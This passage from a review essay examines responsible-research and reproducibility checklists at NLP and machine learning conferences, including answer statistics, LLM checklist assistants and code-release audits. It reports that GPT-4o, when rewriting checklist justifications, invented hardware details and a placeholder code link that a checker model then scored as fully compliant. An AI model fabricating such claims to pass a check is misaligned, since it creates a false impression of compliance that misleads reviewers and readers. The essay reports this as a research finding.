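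The same objection applies to their claim that authors isolate ethics from the rest of the paper. Authors tended to cite the same sections across the questions in part D, and seldom cited those sections in parts B and C. A paper that describes its annotators in a single appendix would produce this pattern whether or not its authors took ethics seriously.

### How good the justifications are

Authors of main-track papers answered "no" about 4,700 times. Fewer than half of these (2,074) needed an explanation, because the others answered parent questions or came under a parent question that did not apply. Jinnath and Zhao counted explanations of more than ten words as adequate and classed the other 44.9% as failures. Of these failures, 213 were empty and 721 had one to ten words.

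About a tenth of the total are empty, and these are clear failures. The share was highest for the question on risks, at 17.1%, compared with 3.1% for the question on AI assistants. Authors were evidently more willing to explain why they had not described their use of AI assistants than why they had not discussed risks. All of these papers were accepted despite the threat of desk rejection, so some gaps evidently did not lead to rejection.

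The 721 brief answers are harder to judge. Jinnath and Zhao give "The artifacts are used with their original license" as an example of an explanation, but it fails their own rule because it has only eight words. Another of their examples, in which an author explains that AI tools only corrected grammar, has eleven words and passes. It tells readers what they need to know, although the author's paper doesn't mention AI tools.

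A long justification can also be a bad one. Jinnath and Zhao's example of an adequate answer explains at some length that the team neither released nor used any datasets or models, so licensing does not apply. But they only judged justifications from authors who had answered "yes" to using or creating artifacts. The explanation therefore contradicts that "yes" unless the team used only code, whose licence the question also covers. Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that word count is a basic measure and that a ten-word answer can be good. Their figure measures how often authors wrote little, which does not support their abstract's claim that nearly half of the explanations were poor or in bad faith.

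### A contradictory form, worked through

Some forms contain contradictory answers. In a hypothetical paper, researchers fine-tune an existing language model on a public dataset of product reviews. They built no new dataset, so they misread "use or create" as "create" and answer "no" to the parent question in part B. They then answer the questions below it anyway.

| Question in part B | Answer | Text beside it |
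|---|---|---|
| Did you use or create artifacts? (parent) | No | None needed |
| Did you cite their creators? | Yes | Section 3 |
| Did you discuss the licence? | No | Blank |
| Did you document the artifacts? | Yes | Section 3.1 |

If the team used no artifacts, it can't have cited their creators or documented them. The form alone doesn't show which answer is wrong, but the paper shows that the team used a dataset and a model. The parent answer is therefore false, and the two "yes" answers are true. Changing the parent answer to "yes" would reveal another fault, because the team would then need to explain the licence, and it left that explanation blank. Jinnath and Zhao's count of empty justifications would miss this blank, since they excluded child questions under a "no". One wrong answer therefore adds a contradiction to their statistics and leaves out an empty justification.

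An author who ticked "yes" without reading the questions could have produced the same form, and the "yes" answers might then be false. Counting contradictions cannot distinguish that author from one who misread a single question.

Jinnath and Zhao give two different figures for how many checklists contain a contradiction. In their abstract, they report 6% of all checklists. In their detailed results, they list 281 of the 1,809 main-track papers (15.5%) and a higher rate for Findings (18.1%). They do not explain the 6%. The 15.5% figure is the better one to use for the main track because it follows from the counts they report.

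Of the 281 papers, 171 have a contradiction in part B. ACL Rolling Review notes that most research on language technology uses artifacts, so the parent answer there is probably the wrong one in most cases, as in the example. These errors are sloppy but hide little. The contradictions in part D, found in 77 papers, matter more because a reviewer who reads that a study used no human participants may skip the question below about ethics approval.

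Jinnath and Zhao propose a form that would disable the sub-questions once an author answers "no" to the main question. In the example, the authors would have stopped after their mistaken "no", and the form would have lost two true answers while appearing consistent. It would be safer to show authors the conflict and ask which answer they meant.

Real forms also contain mismatches that this method doesn't detect. Wu and colleagues answered "yes" to having used or created artifacts. They then marked the question on citing creators "not applicable" and the one on intended use "no", but beside both they named the section that describes their data. They also ticked "yes" for having discussed hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training a model, and explained that they had used none. These look like slips, and their written comments are more informative than the boxes they ticked.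 The method would still count the form as consistent because no child answer conflicts with its parent.

### Which authors the figures describe

EMNLP published forms only for accepted papers. If authors who are careless on the form are also careless elsewhere, as the chairs of ACL 2023 suspected, rejected papers would have worse forms and the figures would make the field look better than it is. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, who had access to rejected submissions, found that papers with more "yes" answers on an older checklist were more likely to be accepted.

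The comparison between the main track and Findings is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Findings authors answered "yes" slightly less often than main-track authors (55.5% against 57.8%) and contradicted themselves slightly more often. Their explanations for "no" answers were no worse overall, with 44.6% empty or brief. Findings papers also passed review, so the comparison provides little evidence about rejected papers.

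Some mismatches between form and paper may have arisen after submission, because authors can revise an accepted paper before publication. Jinnath and Zhao could not tell whether the form still described the final version.

The forms are also a poor test of whether publicity makes authors more careful. In *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), ACL Rolling Review hoped that authors would think harder about their answers if the whole community could see them. Jinnath and Zhao believe that authors knew when they submitted that their answers would be published. But the announcement is dated 11 June 2025 and addresses people planning to commit a paper to EMNLP, which authors do after submitting their paper and form to ACL Rolling Review. Some may have filled in the form before they knew that anyone outside the review process would read their answers, so forms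 from later conferences will be a better test.

### Whether a "yes" is true

None of these counts shows how often a paper contains what its authors say it does. Checking that requires reading the sections cited in their checklist answers. Jinnath and Zhao matched about 91% of these section references with the corresponding text and released the result, but did not have time to analyse it.

The most direct evidence comes from a comparison that Galarnyk and colleagues made for another purpose. They had language models answer the 2023 checklist for 93 long ACL papers and compared the models' answers with the authors' own. The answers matched between 73% and 82% of the time, depending on the model and on how they gave it the paper. They call this match rate accuracy, which assumes that the authors were right, so a model that correctly answers "no" where the authors wrongly answered "yes" is counted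 as making an error.

Authors and models agreed least on a question in part C about the number of parameters in the models used in the paper, the total computing time, and the hardware. In a sample of the disagreements, the researchers found authors who had answered "yes" and given only a section number. The models had answered "no" because they did not find all three facts, and total computing time was almost always missing. In one case, according to the model, the authors had named the type of language model they used but not its size or how long the experiments ran.

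Some of these authors could defend their answers, because ACL Rolling Review concedes that the true answer is often more nuanced than yes or no and tells authors to use their judgement. The models may also have missed some details. Still, a reader who sees "yes" and looks for the amount of computing used often won't find it. Counting ticks records these partly true answers as full adherence.

Reporting on human annotators, the people who label data or rate a model's output, has similar gaps. Part D covers how researchers recruited, instructed and paid them. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,603 papers published at ACL venues between 2018 and 2025, using a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks. Authors frequently reported how they had recruited annotators, what expertise the annotators had and how much they had labelled. They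 often left out pay, training, language skills and demographic background, although ACL Rolling Review has asked about pay and demographics since it introduced the form. Reporting improved over the eight years but remained uneven.

An omission in a paper doesn't mean the authors filled in the form falsely, because they may have answered "no" and explained why. Kunilovskaya and colleagues did not compare the papers with the forms. Researchers could now make that comparison for EMNLP 2025 by combining Kunilovskaya and colleagues' method with Jinnath and Zhao's data. This would show how many authors say they reported their annotators' pay but did not.

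### A language model that checks the answers

At NeurIPS 2024, authors could have a language model check their checklist answers before they submitted. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) built the tool on OpenAI's GPT-4 and reported on the trial in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*. Authors uploaded their paper with the completed checklist, which then had fifteen questions. For each question, the software sent GPT-4 the answer, the justification, the official guidelines and the text of the paper. GPT-4 returned written comments and a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Authors saw a green mark for a score of 1 and an orange "needs improvement" for anything lower. Reviewers and organisers did not see the feedback or scores.

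The trial was small and voluntary. Participants uploaded 234 submissions, but these covered only 184 different papers because some authors returned with revised versions. The conference received 17,491 papers, according to a later summary for the Peer Review Congress, so about 1% of them went through the assistant. People who volunteer for an extra check a few days before a deadline probably care more about the checklist than most.

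The model gave every submission at least eight orange marks out of fifteen, and more than half received twelve or more. Goldberg and colleagues had expected it to be too harsh and had told it to use the lowest score sparingly. Because the model found fault with most answers on every form, its marks are not much use for estimating how many answers are false.

Of the 63 participants who completed surveys both before and after using the tool, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change their paper or their checklist. Their expectations beforehand had been higher. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 reported inaccurate comments, often requests for something already in the paper, and 14 described the tool as too strict. One comment mistook a thought experiment for a real one and requested details of the set-up. Another treated the word "interpretability", which refers to understanding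 how a model works, as a sign that the research involved human subjects.

The tool was least consistent on ethics. Before the trial, Goldberg and colleagues ran the same papers through it several times to see whether the scores were stable. For fourteen questions, the scores varied much less between runs on one paper than between different papers. The exception was the question of whether the research conformed to the NeurIPS Code of Ethics. Rerunning the same paper changed that score about as much as switching to another paper, so an orange mark on that question gave authors almost no information about their own work.

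### What authors changed

In thirty-five survey responses, authors described specific changes they intended to make. The most common change, in fourteen responses, was to improve the justifications on the checklist. In six, authors planned to add details about experiments, data or computing, and in two, they planned to correct a wrong answer. None of the main themes that Goldberg and colleagues list concerns harm to society or a change to the research itself, which is unsurprising because the deadline was a few days away.

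In 40 cases, authors uploaded the same paper again, and in 39 of those they had changed at least one justification. More than half of the changed justifications at least doubled in length. In 22 cases, authors had changed at least one answer, usually only one. In three cases, they changed the answer on broader impacts from "not applicable" to "yes".

Those three are the most interesting, because the comments may have prompted them to think about their work's effects on society for the first time. They may equally have pointed to a sentence already in the paper, or added one to get a green mark. Goldberg and colleagues compared only the checklists, not the papers, so the trial can't show which happened. It also had no comparison group, and authors often revise heavily in the week before a deadline. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the changes to the tool and recommend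 randomised experiments.

### Better answers about an unchanged paper

Goldberg and colleagues then tested what would happen if a conference used such a tool to enforce the checklist. They gave a second model, GPT-4o, the authors' original justifications and the assistant's comments, and prompted it to rewrite the justifications without changing the paper. It had three attempts at each, the same number authors had been allowed, and kept the highest-scoring version. The researchers then ran the chosen versions through the assistant three more times to check whether the gains were due to chance.

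Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the rewriting may have made true answers clearer, but the researchers also found fabricated details in the new justifications. GPT-4o had described hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper and had given a placeholder web address as the location of the code. The assistant gave these answers full marks, although it had access to the paper and could have checked it for the hardware. In its account of the experiment, NeurIPS warned that authors could use this method to create "a false impression of compliance" with little effort.

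Language models have improved greatly since 2024, and by 2026 Kunilovskaya and colleagues could use Gemini-3.1-Pro to extract facts about annotators. It agreed with a settled human reading about as well as two people agreed with each other (0.61 and 0.59, on a scale where 1 is perfect). A conference could probably now automate checks for plain facts such as hourly pay. The checker would be harder to fool if it ignored the justification and searched only the paper, because authors would then have to put any false statement in the paper, where readers could hold them accountable for it.

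Automated checking works less well for risks. A program can confirm that a paper has a paragraph on misuse, but a language model can write that paragraph as easily as it can write a justification for a checklist answer.

### Tools that draft the answers

The NeurIPS assistant commented on answers that authors had already written, but other tools write the first draft. Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues (2024), who observed that authors often fill in the form at the last moment, presented an early one in *ACL Ready*. Authors upload their paper, and the software splits it into sections and searches for passages relevant to each question. It then instructs a language model to behave like the paper's author and return an answer, a section name and a justification. In tests, completing the whole form this way took 44 seconds on average. The software leaves only the question about AI assistants entirely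 to the authors.

The 2025 version, ConfReady, also handles the NeurIPS checklist. To discourage blind copying, Galarnyk and colleagues restrict the section names to those that exist in the paper and make authors go through every part of the form before downloading it. They present the tool as an aid to reflection and warn against using it to replace the author's judgement.

Thirteen students tried the 2024 version of the tool, and twelve found it useful and easy to use. But each student tested it on a randomly chosen EMNLP 2023 paper rather than their own, so the study could not show whether the tool makes authors reflect on their work.

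A model that drafts checklist answers could plausibly help authors fix omissions that take little reflection to notice, such as a missing figure for computing time. An author who sees a drafted "no" beside that question learns in under a minute that the number is missing and can add it. In the 2023 papers, authors had often answered "yes" to that question on partial evidence, so the model's stricter reading would have been a useful correction.

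The order of work matters more for questions about risks. An author who has to write an answer must at least consider who might misuse the work, whereas one who receives a fluent draft only has to decide whether it looks acceptable. The model also works from the paper, so it can find a discussion of risks that is already there but not facts the team left out. In the Parkinson's example, the draft would miss that the speakers never agreed to medical use of their voices unless the paper mentioned it. Nobody appears to have tested whether authors who start from a draft think less about risk than those who start from an empty box.

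It is also unclear how many authors let a language model write their checklist answers. Goldberg and colleagues cite an estimate that by January 2024 authors had used language models to rewrite substantial parts of 17.5% of abstracts in computer science preprints, and the tools have become far more common since. In the 2023 forms, authors disclosed using AI in their writing for 123 of the 1,975 papers. Both figures concern the papers, not the checklist answers. The checklist question covers the use of AI in "research, coding, or writing", and an author could reasonably assume this excludes filling in the checklist.

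Because of machine drafting, a complete and consistent form no longer suggests that someone took care over it. A specific, well-worded justification used to be modest evidence that someone had spent time on the question, because it took effort to write, but an author can now generate one for every question in less than a minute. A blank or contradictory form still suggests that nobody took much care. If the empty justifications and contradictions that Jinnath and Zhao counted disappear from future EMNLP forms, authors may be thinking harder about their answers or using better software to write them.

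## Whether reproducibility questions led to more code and fuller reporting

Outsiders can observe the effect of the reproducibility questions more easily than that of the questions on ethics and risk, because they can look for code that authors claim to have released. A written justification is harder to verify, since a language model can produce one for work that nobody did. Releasing code also counts as conduct because it requires researchers to do more than add text to the paper.

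### The NeurIPS programme of 2019

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes three measures that NeurIPS introduced together to improve reproducibility. Reproducibility here means that someone else can obtain similar results from the same data and code.

Under a new code policy, NeurIPS expected authors who had run experiments with a new algorithm to release code with the final version of an accepted paper, but it did not enforce this. Authors could supply a reimplementation instead of the code they had used, and the code did not have to run if it depended on private data or unusual hardware. Authors also had to complete a reproducibility checklist at submission and again with the final version. One item was a link to downloadable code. NeurIPS also invited volunteers, many of them students on machine learning courses,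 to reproduce the results of accepted papers. They signed up for 173 papers, about one in eight.

The share of accepted papers with code in the final version rose from less than 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019.

The checklist probably contributed little to this change. ICML had no such checklist in 2019, but it strongly encouraged authors to submit code and told them this would count in decisions. About two thirds of its accepted papers had code in the final version. The NeurIPS comparison also lacks a year without a checklist, because the organisers had already tried an earlier one on the final versions of the 2018 papers.

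The timing within 2019 also suggests that the code policy, rather than the checklist, led to more code. Only 40% of submissions came with code, although their authors had to complete the checklist. The policy took effect at the final-version stage, when 74.4% of accepted papers had code. This evidence is limited because the first figure covers all submissions and the second only accepted papers. Some authors also hold their code back until a paper is accepted, and those from industry in particular often released it only at the final stage.

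An existing trend could also explain part of the rise. The only earlier figure Pineau and colleagues give for NeurIPS is "<50%", which is too vague to show whether the share was already growing. The volunteers started work after the final versions were due, so they could have had an influence only if authors expected them. Pineau and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence that any of the three measures improved the research or the papers.

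Reviewers provided a rough check on authors' answers. When authors said they had provided code at submission, at least one reviewer confirmed it in 71.5% of cases. In the remaining cases, some authors may have answered falsely, and some reviewers may have overlooked a link.

### What 10,405 NLP submissions reveal

The ACL conferences introduced a similar checklist in 2020. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, obtained the anonymous answers for EMNLP 2020, NAACL 2021, ACL 2021 and EMNLP 2021. After removing withdrawn and desk-rejected papers, they had 10,405 submissions, including those that reviewers later rejected. The checklist had 17 or 18 items, depending on the conference, and covered details such as the number of parameters in each model and the computing equipment used. Authors had to answer the items to submit a paper, but they did not have to include the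 information in the paper.

Submissions with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. Magnusson and colleagues grouped submissions by their number of "yes" answers, and this number accounted for about half the variation in acceptance rates between the groups (r² = 0.53). Because this figure is based on group averages, it overstates how well the checklist predicts whether a single paper is accepted. Across all items, the acceptance rate was 0.9 percentage points above average for "yes" answers and 0.7 points below average for "no" answers.

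The link does not mean that answering "yes", or even adding the information, gets a paper accepted. A team with plenty of time and computing power can run more experiments, report more details and write a better paper. The items also suit some papers better than others. Authors who train no models have little to report about training, and reviewers may judge their papers differently for unrelated reasons.

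The 664 submissions whose authors answered "yes" to every question had acceptance rates between 3 and 10 percentage points below average, depending on the conference. These papers would have had the highest rates if reviewers had rewarded "yes" answers. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many of these authors were trying to get past the form quickly, and conclude that reviewers judged the papers and not the answers.

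In all, 848 submissions (8.2%) had the same answer for every item. Of these, 664 had only "yes", 94 had only "not applicable", one had only "no", and 89 were left blank at NAACL, where the form allowed it. One item, a clear description of the model or method, served as an attention check because nearly every paper has one. Authors answered "yes" to it 96.3% of the time. The check can catch people who click "no" or "not applicable" without reading, but not those who click "yes".

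In 45.9% of submissions, authors claimed to link to their code. If reviewers would have confirmed the same proportion of these claims as at NeurIPS, the true share was about a third. Some authors may also have answered "yes" because they planned to release code later. Reviewers rated papers with code 0.30 points higher for reproducibility on a five-point scale, but acceptance rates were nearly the same with and without code. Authors therefore had little reason to think that code would get their paper accepted.

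It is harder to tell whether the checklist led to fuller reporting. Before the checklist existed, a team that included Smith and Dodge read 50 papers from EMNLP 2018 and recorded what each paper reported. Magnusson and colleagues could compare ten items with those records, and eight were more common after the checklist was introduced. But the later figures come from authors' own checklist answers, so overclaiming could explain part of the increase. Those answers then barely changed between the four conferences, so if reporting did improve, it improved early and then stopped improving, much as the ACL limitations sections did.

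### The same survey in 2022 and 2024

Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, surveyed 149 researchers in 2022 and another 149 in 2024, with the same mix of students and non-students from NLP and machine learning. No single question about views or practice showed a statistically significant change. Thomson and colleagues then asked two people from the same research group, neither an author of the study, to sort the possible answers by whether they supported three broader claims. On this measure, the 2024 group was more aware of reproducibility and tried to reproduce results more often. It also took more steps to make its own work reproducible, but that increase was too small to rule out chance.

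In 2024, 77% of survey respondents said they always or frequently released the code for their models. That figure may be too high, because people who care about reproducibility are more likely to answer such a survey, and respondents may overstate how often they follow good practice. For example, 60% of those who had run human evaluations said they usually ran one alongside automatic scores. But when two of the survey's authors and another researcher examined 115 ACL papers that contained an evaluation, only 21 included a human evaluation.

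Among PhD students, 86% said they always or frequently released code, compared with about 70% of people who had finished their doctorate at least ten years earlier. The gap could mean habits are changing with each generation, as supporters of the ethics questions also hope. But the groups are small, and students probably write more of the code themselves.

### Whether the code exists

Audits avoid the problem of self-report. In *Position*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) audited papers accepted at five machine learning and computer vision conferences from 2021 to 2025. They used a language model to pick out the most likely link to each paper's code, tried to download the repository, and had the model judge whether it contained code for training or testing. They adjusted the model's instructions until its judgements matched human judgements on 100 papers.

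For NeurIPS 2023, the model found a likely link in 73% of papers. The researchers could download a repository for 58%, and only 46% had training or test code. Some repositories contained just a short description, and the researchers note that a "code coming soon" promise can stay up for more than a year.

Their counts make it possible to compare NeurIPS with two conferences that rely more on encouragement.

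| Conference | Approach to reproducibility | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Compulsory checklist | 38% | 46% | 49% |
| ICLR | Optional reproducibility statement | 48% | 52% | 51% |
| ICML | Encouragement to submit code | 31% | 42% | 44% |

ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, had no compulsory checklist but had the highest share throughout. ICML gained slightly more than NeurIPS. The conferences attract different mixes of papers, so the checklist may still have had an effect, but there is no sign of a large one.

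The NeurIPS figure for 2025 may also be too high. The total for "training or test code" rose by more than a quarter that year, while the separate counts for training code and test code rose far less. If the two counts had overlapped as much as in 2024, the figure would be about 42%. Hicsonmez and colleagues' counts for ICLR and ICML are almost flat in 2025, although they report a marked decline at all five conferences.

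All these shares are well below the 74.4% for NeurIPS 2019. That figure includes any paper with a link, whereas the audit counted only repositories that still existed, sometimes years later, and contained code. Links can expire quickly. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) covers 104 papers on using language models to confirm security flaws in software. The researchers could access materials for 59 of them. Two more became unavailable between the first check and the download because their authors had used a temporary service meant for anonymous review.

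### Whether the code runs

Fewer researchers have tried to run the code. *System Log Parsing with Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a study by Olszewski and colleagues of 750 machine learning papers from leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. About 59% had no code or data to reproduce the work. The researchers examined the materials for nearly 300 papers, and for more than half of those papers the materials would not run at all. *NLP Reproducibility For All* (2023) reports that, of 24 language technology papers considered, researchers could accurately reproduce the results of three in a reasonable time on a single graphics processor. Some of the others may have sound code but need more time or computing power.

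*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a stricter approach, used at STAI-X 2026, a small conference that accepted 36 papers. For every table and figure of experimental results, authors gave the command that would reproduce it, the expected output and running time, and whether outsiders could reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all. An AI agent tested each result for up to 30 minutes. Human reviewers then decided which problems to raise, and the conference would not publish a paper until its authors had resolved them.

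At the first check, 48 of the 133 results produced output. In 68 of the 85 failures, the agent concluded that authors had nothing to fix, for instance because they had already declared that an experiment would take too long. Reviewers raised 20 problems in ten papers, including missing code and code that differed from the paper. They closed all 20 after authors fixed the problem or explained what they had done, although some results were still not reproduced.

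The checklist answers were useful because someone acted on them. When Dong and colleagues reran the audit on the ten papers with a blank checklist, the agent flagged 72% of results for authors to act on, compared with 58% when it had their answers. The authors' explanations had evidently cleared up some apparent faults. The audit enforced the checklist rather than just endorsing it, but it covered only 36 papers, whereas NeurIPS accepts thousands.

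### Why a checkable question may do more than an open one

Readers can often check in a minute whether authors have released their code, so the first person who wants to use it may discover a false "yes". Showing that a discussion of risks is incomplete is much harder, because the reader has to think of the missing risk. This may be one reason why, at EMNLP 2025, Jinnath and Zhao found more "yes" answers on reproducibility than on risk, though authors may simply find reproducibility easier to write about.

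Authors also have to upload files to truthfully answer "yes" to the code question, whereas they can answer "yes" to a question on whether they discussed risks just by writing a paragraph, without changing the project.

Timing also matters less for code, because the code already exists when authors complete the form. By contrast, authors may have to repeat their experiments to calculate error bars, which show how much a result varies, and that is hard to do at a deadline. On the 2019 NeurIPS checklist, authors marked error bars not applicable for 36% of submissions, although only 9% of submissions were mainly about theory.

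Authors may also benefit from releasing code. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with code had, on average, more than twice as many citations as papers without it. This may be because better or more popular papers are more likely to come with code. But authors who believe that code attracts citations still have a reason to share it, whereas being frank about misuse brings no comparable reward.

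None of the studies tests this explanation directly. A conference could test it by asking some authors an open question about a harm and others a checkable one. For example, it could ask the invented team with the Parkinson's model "Did the speakers consent to medical use of their recordings?" instead of "What are the risks of your work?" The narrower question would expose the problem that the student missed. It would not prompt anyone to think about insurers, because a checkable question covers only the harms that its writers foresaw. Reproducibility questions can also conflict with questions about harm. This team could improve its reproducibility answers by publishing the model, even though it might do better to restrict access.

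Authors can also satisfy a checkable question with very little, as the repositories without code show. NeurIPS asks authors to include a licence file with their code so that others know how they may use it. Yet *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025) found that repositories for 2024 NeurIPS papers were less likely to have one than those for ICML or ICLR papers. Although checking for the file is easy, the request has little force if nobody does so.

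The reproducibility questions cover only some of the ways an experiment can mislead. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and identifies 22 recurring concerns about how researchers evaluate language systems. The ACL checklist addresses eight of these concerns, and the NeurIPS checklist addresses six of the same eight. Dhar and colleagues counted a concern even if a question addressed it only in part, so these figures are generous.

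Most of the concerns the checklists cover are about disclosure, such as how authors split their data or what instructions they gave annotators. Neither checklist has a specific question on whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, or whether its reference answers are correct. Authors could not settle either question with a link or a section number. A team could release code that reproduces every number in its paper even if its model scored well by exploiting accidental clues in the test questions.

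## What researchers say about time, effort and changes of plan

A paragraph about risk doesn't show how long its author thought about it, so several teams have asked researchers how they approach questions about risk. Some teams have also asked whether thinking about harm ever led the researchers to change a project.

### Time spent on the first statements

In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed researchers about the new NeurIPS requirement. They shared an anonymous questionnaire on social media, email lists and Slack channels, and 50 people answered, 37 of whom had submitted a paper. NeurIPS received more than 9,000 papers that year. People with strong feelings about the requirement were probably more likely to reply, and Abuhamad and Rheault did not check whether their respondents resembled NeurIPS authors in general.

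The vast majority of respondents spent less than two hours on the statement, and almost half did not find it challenging. About 84% wrote it with their co-authors and without outside help. The other 16%, or about six people, took different approaches, such as asking for help. Two hours can be enough, since a theorist may have nothing to add after ten minutes, but it leaves almost no time to read about an unfamiliar harm or consult the people it might affect.

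More than three quarters of researchers who had submitted believed that reviewers ignored the statements, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would assess them, but 43% were confident that their own was adequate. Most of those who had spent less than an hour on theirs had their papers accepted, so they had little reason to spend longer the next time.

Supporters valued the thinking that went into the statements more than the statements themselves. One wrote that the requirement "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". Opponents called it a burden on overworked people or an exercise in speculation. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Some respondents did not feel qualified to write about impact. When asked what would have helped most, 92% chose examples of good statements. But one respondent predicted that authors would take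 "inspiration" from earlier papers until the statements became a formality, so examples could also make copying easier.

### Concern without a routine

Most AI researchers surveyed accept some responsibility in principle. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of 524 machine learning researchers, a strong majority supported reviewing work for possible harms before publication. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), two thirds of 4,260 AI researchers agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world impacts. The team sent this survey to 99,516 people in summer 2024 and analysed answers from about 4% of them, so the respondents may care more about these issues than their colleagues do.

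For *That's important, but...*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities. All did applied research and had built working systems, and nine worked mainly in AI or related areas. All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so proactively. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none.

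The consequences of research came up by chance in meetings, or when a grant application, an IRB application or a conference required researchers to address them. This supports the case for requirements, because without them some researchers might never consider the consequences of their work. But several interviewees called the statements that conferences require superficial. One said the statements make people think about consequences while writing a paper, not while designing a study.

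More recent interviews with computer security researchers are somewhat more encouraging. USENIX Security, a leading conference in that field, made an ethics section compulsory in 2025. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers about this and other ethics rules. More than half said that ethics sections help them reflect. One said they had thought more about ethics for USENIX than for any other conference, and now use that reflection as a baseline for new papers.

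Two junior researchers, however, had copied text from other papers or used a language model to write the section. The interview findings also don't fully apply to AI, because security researchers often look for weaknesses in systems that other people rely on, so their work itself raises ethical questions.

### What made people change their plans

Thirteen of the 20 computer scientists told Do and colleagues that an unintended consequence had influenced a later research decision. Three adjusted a current project, three found a new research direction, three ended a project or dropped an idea, and five consulted experts (one person did two of these). Most of these changes came after something had gone wrong or outsiders had complained. One researcher changed topics after reading comments on Reddit about a video of her project. Another spent more time than planned on content moderation after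 test users objected to what they saw.

In one case the change came earlier, when an adviser turned down a doctoral student's idea because it could have harmful uses. The decision did not involve a conference form, and it would not be visible in any published paper. None of the changes that Do and colleagues describe in detail began with a conference statement.

Authors can also revise a paper heavily for reviewers without reconsidering their research. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) invited 25 authors to discuss what they did after a reviewer flagged their paper on ethical grounds and the conference did not publish it, and three agreed. One had mostly added metrics and a table, and another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods essentially unchanged. The third had cut the disputed material and recruited 5,000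 people for another round of annotation, yet described the main criticism as "really about my presentation". Three authors are too few to generalize from, but their accounts suggest that even extensive revisions may be attempts to get a paper published.

### How far to trust these accounts

Researchers' admissions are more believable than their statements of support for ethics. A junior researcher who admits to copying an ethics section has little reason to make that up, but agreeing that ethics matters is easy and makes a good impression. Do and colleagues warn that their interviewees may have exaggerated their concern and played down harms they had caused.

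Researchers' stated plans are also weak evidence that checklists change research. For example, the change NeurIPS authors most often told Goldberg and colleagues they would make was to write better justifications on the form.

Interviews are good at revealing reasons that nobody could infer from a paper, such as fear of a manager or confusion about the question. They can also show that a certain kind of change happens, but not how common it is, because the samples are small and people who care about ethics are more likely to take part. Researchers also can't reliably say what they would have done without the requirement. Someone who restricted access to a model might credit the checklist when a colleague had already convinced them to do it, or might forget that the idea first came from a checklist question.

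### Why answers are thin

Researchers give three main reasons for thin answers: they gain little by naming harms, they lack training, and they are asked too late. They have little incentive because their careers depend on publications. Several people interviewed by Do and colleagues felt that stopping to consider consequences would slow them down, and one doubted that reviewers would take the statement seriously.

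Researchers at companies may also fear for their jobs. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2025) interviewed 25 researchers with experience at 12 technology companies for *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing*. One junior researcher worried that people, especially those under 18, might misuse his team's face-swapping algorithm, but said nothing because he did not want to be "a buzz killer". Another said that layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged colleagues from raising harms with managers.

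Many of the industry researchers considered harm the responsibility of product teams. This was partly reasonable, because they often did not know whether or how a product would use their work. But if product teams rely on researchers to warn them, each group can leave it to the other to look for harms. One industry expert told Deng and colleagues that impact assessments at her organisation improved drastically once researchers learned that managers and some senior executives would read them. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that some researchers can write better assessments when they expect someone important to read them.

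Training is a separate problem, because many researchers misunderstand what the question covers. All but two of the 25 industry researchers confused effects on society with research integrity or the protection of study participants. Some of Do and colleagues' interviewees relied on IRBs to catch wider harms, although US rules bar these boards from considering them. Others assumed that research with a good purpose was unlikely to do harm. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), most of the researchers interviewed (12) believed their work would not influence how other researchers and users view human communication, so they could sincerely answer "not applicable".

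The industry interviews directly support the third explanation, timing. Sixteen of the 25 researchers said they start thinking about an impact statement only when the paper deadline is near. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) proposes collecting statements a week before the paper, when authors register their abstract. Authors would then write the statement before the final rush, but still too late to change most of the work.

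Offering ethics advice earlier only helps if researchers use it. Two senior security researchers told Hantke and colleagues that a service offering ethics advice on papers had closed because few people used it. The authors who most needed advice might not have realised they needed it.

### A trial of earlier, more detailed questions

Deng and colleagues also tested whether more guidance would help. They worked with researchers and experts to develop a template of 16 questions about a project's intended uses, the people it might affect, its possible harms and ways to reduce them. Fifteen research interns at a large US technology company then had a week to complete it for a current project. Only three were preparing a publication, so most could still change their plans.

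The interns spent 81 minutes on average, within the two hours that most of the 2020 respondents had needed. Twelve agreed that the template had convinced them, or further convinced them, to consider possible harms. One, who was building assistive technology for blind people, had assumed that it could do no harm. While filling in the template, she noticed unintended consequences and said she would update the design. This is the clearest example in these studies of a written question prompting a researcher to plan a change to the research itself, though a one-week trial could not show whether she made the change.

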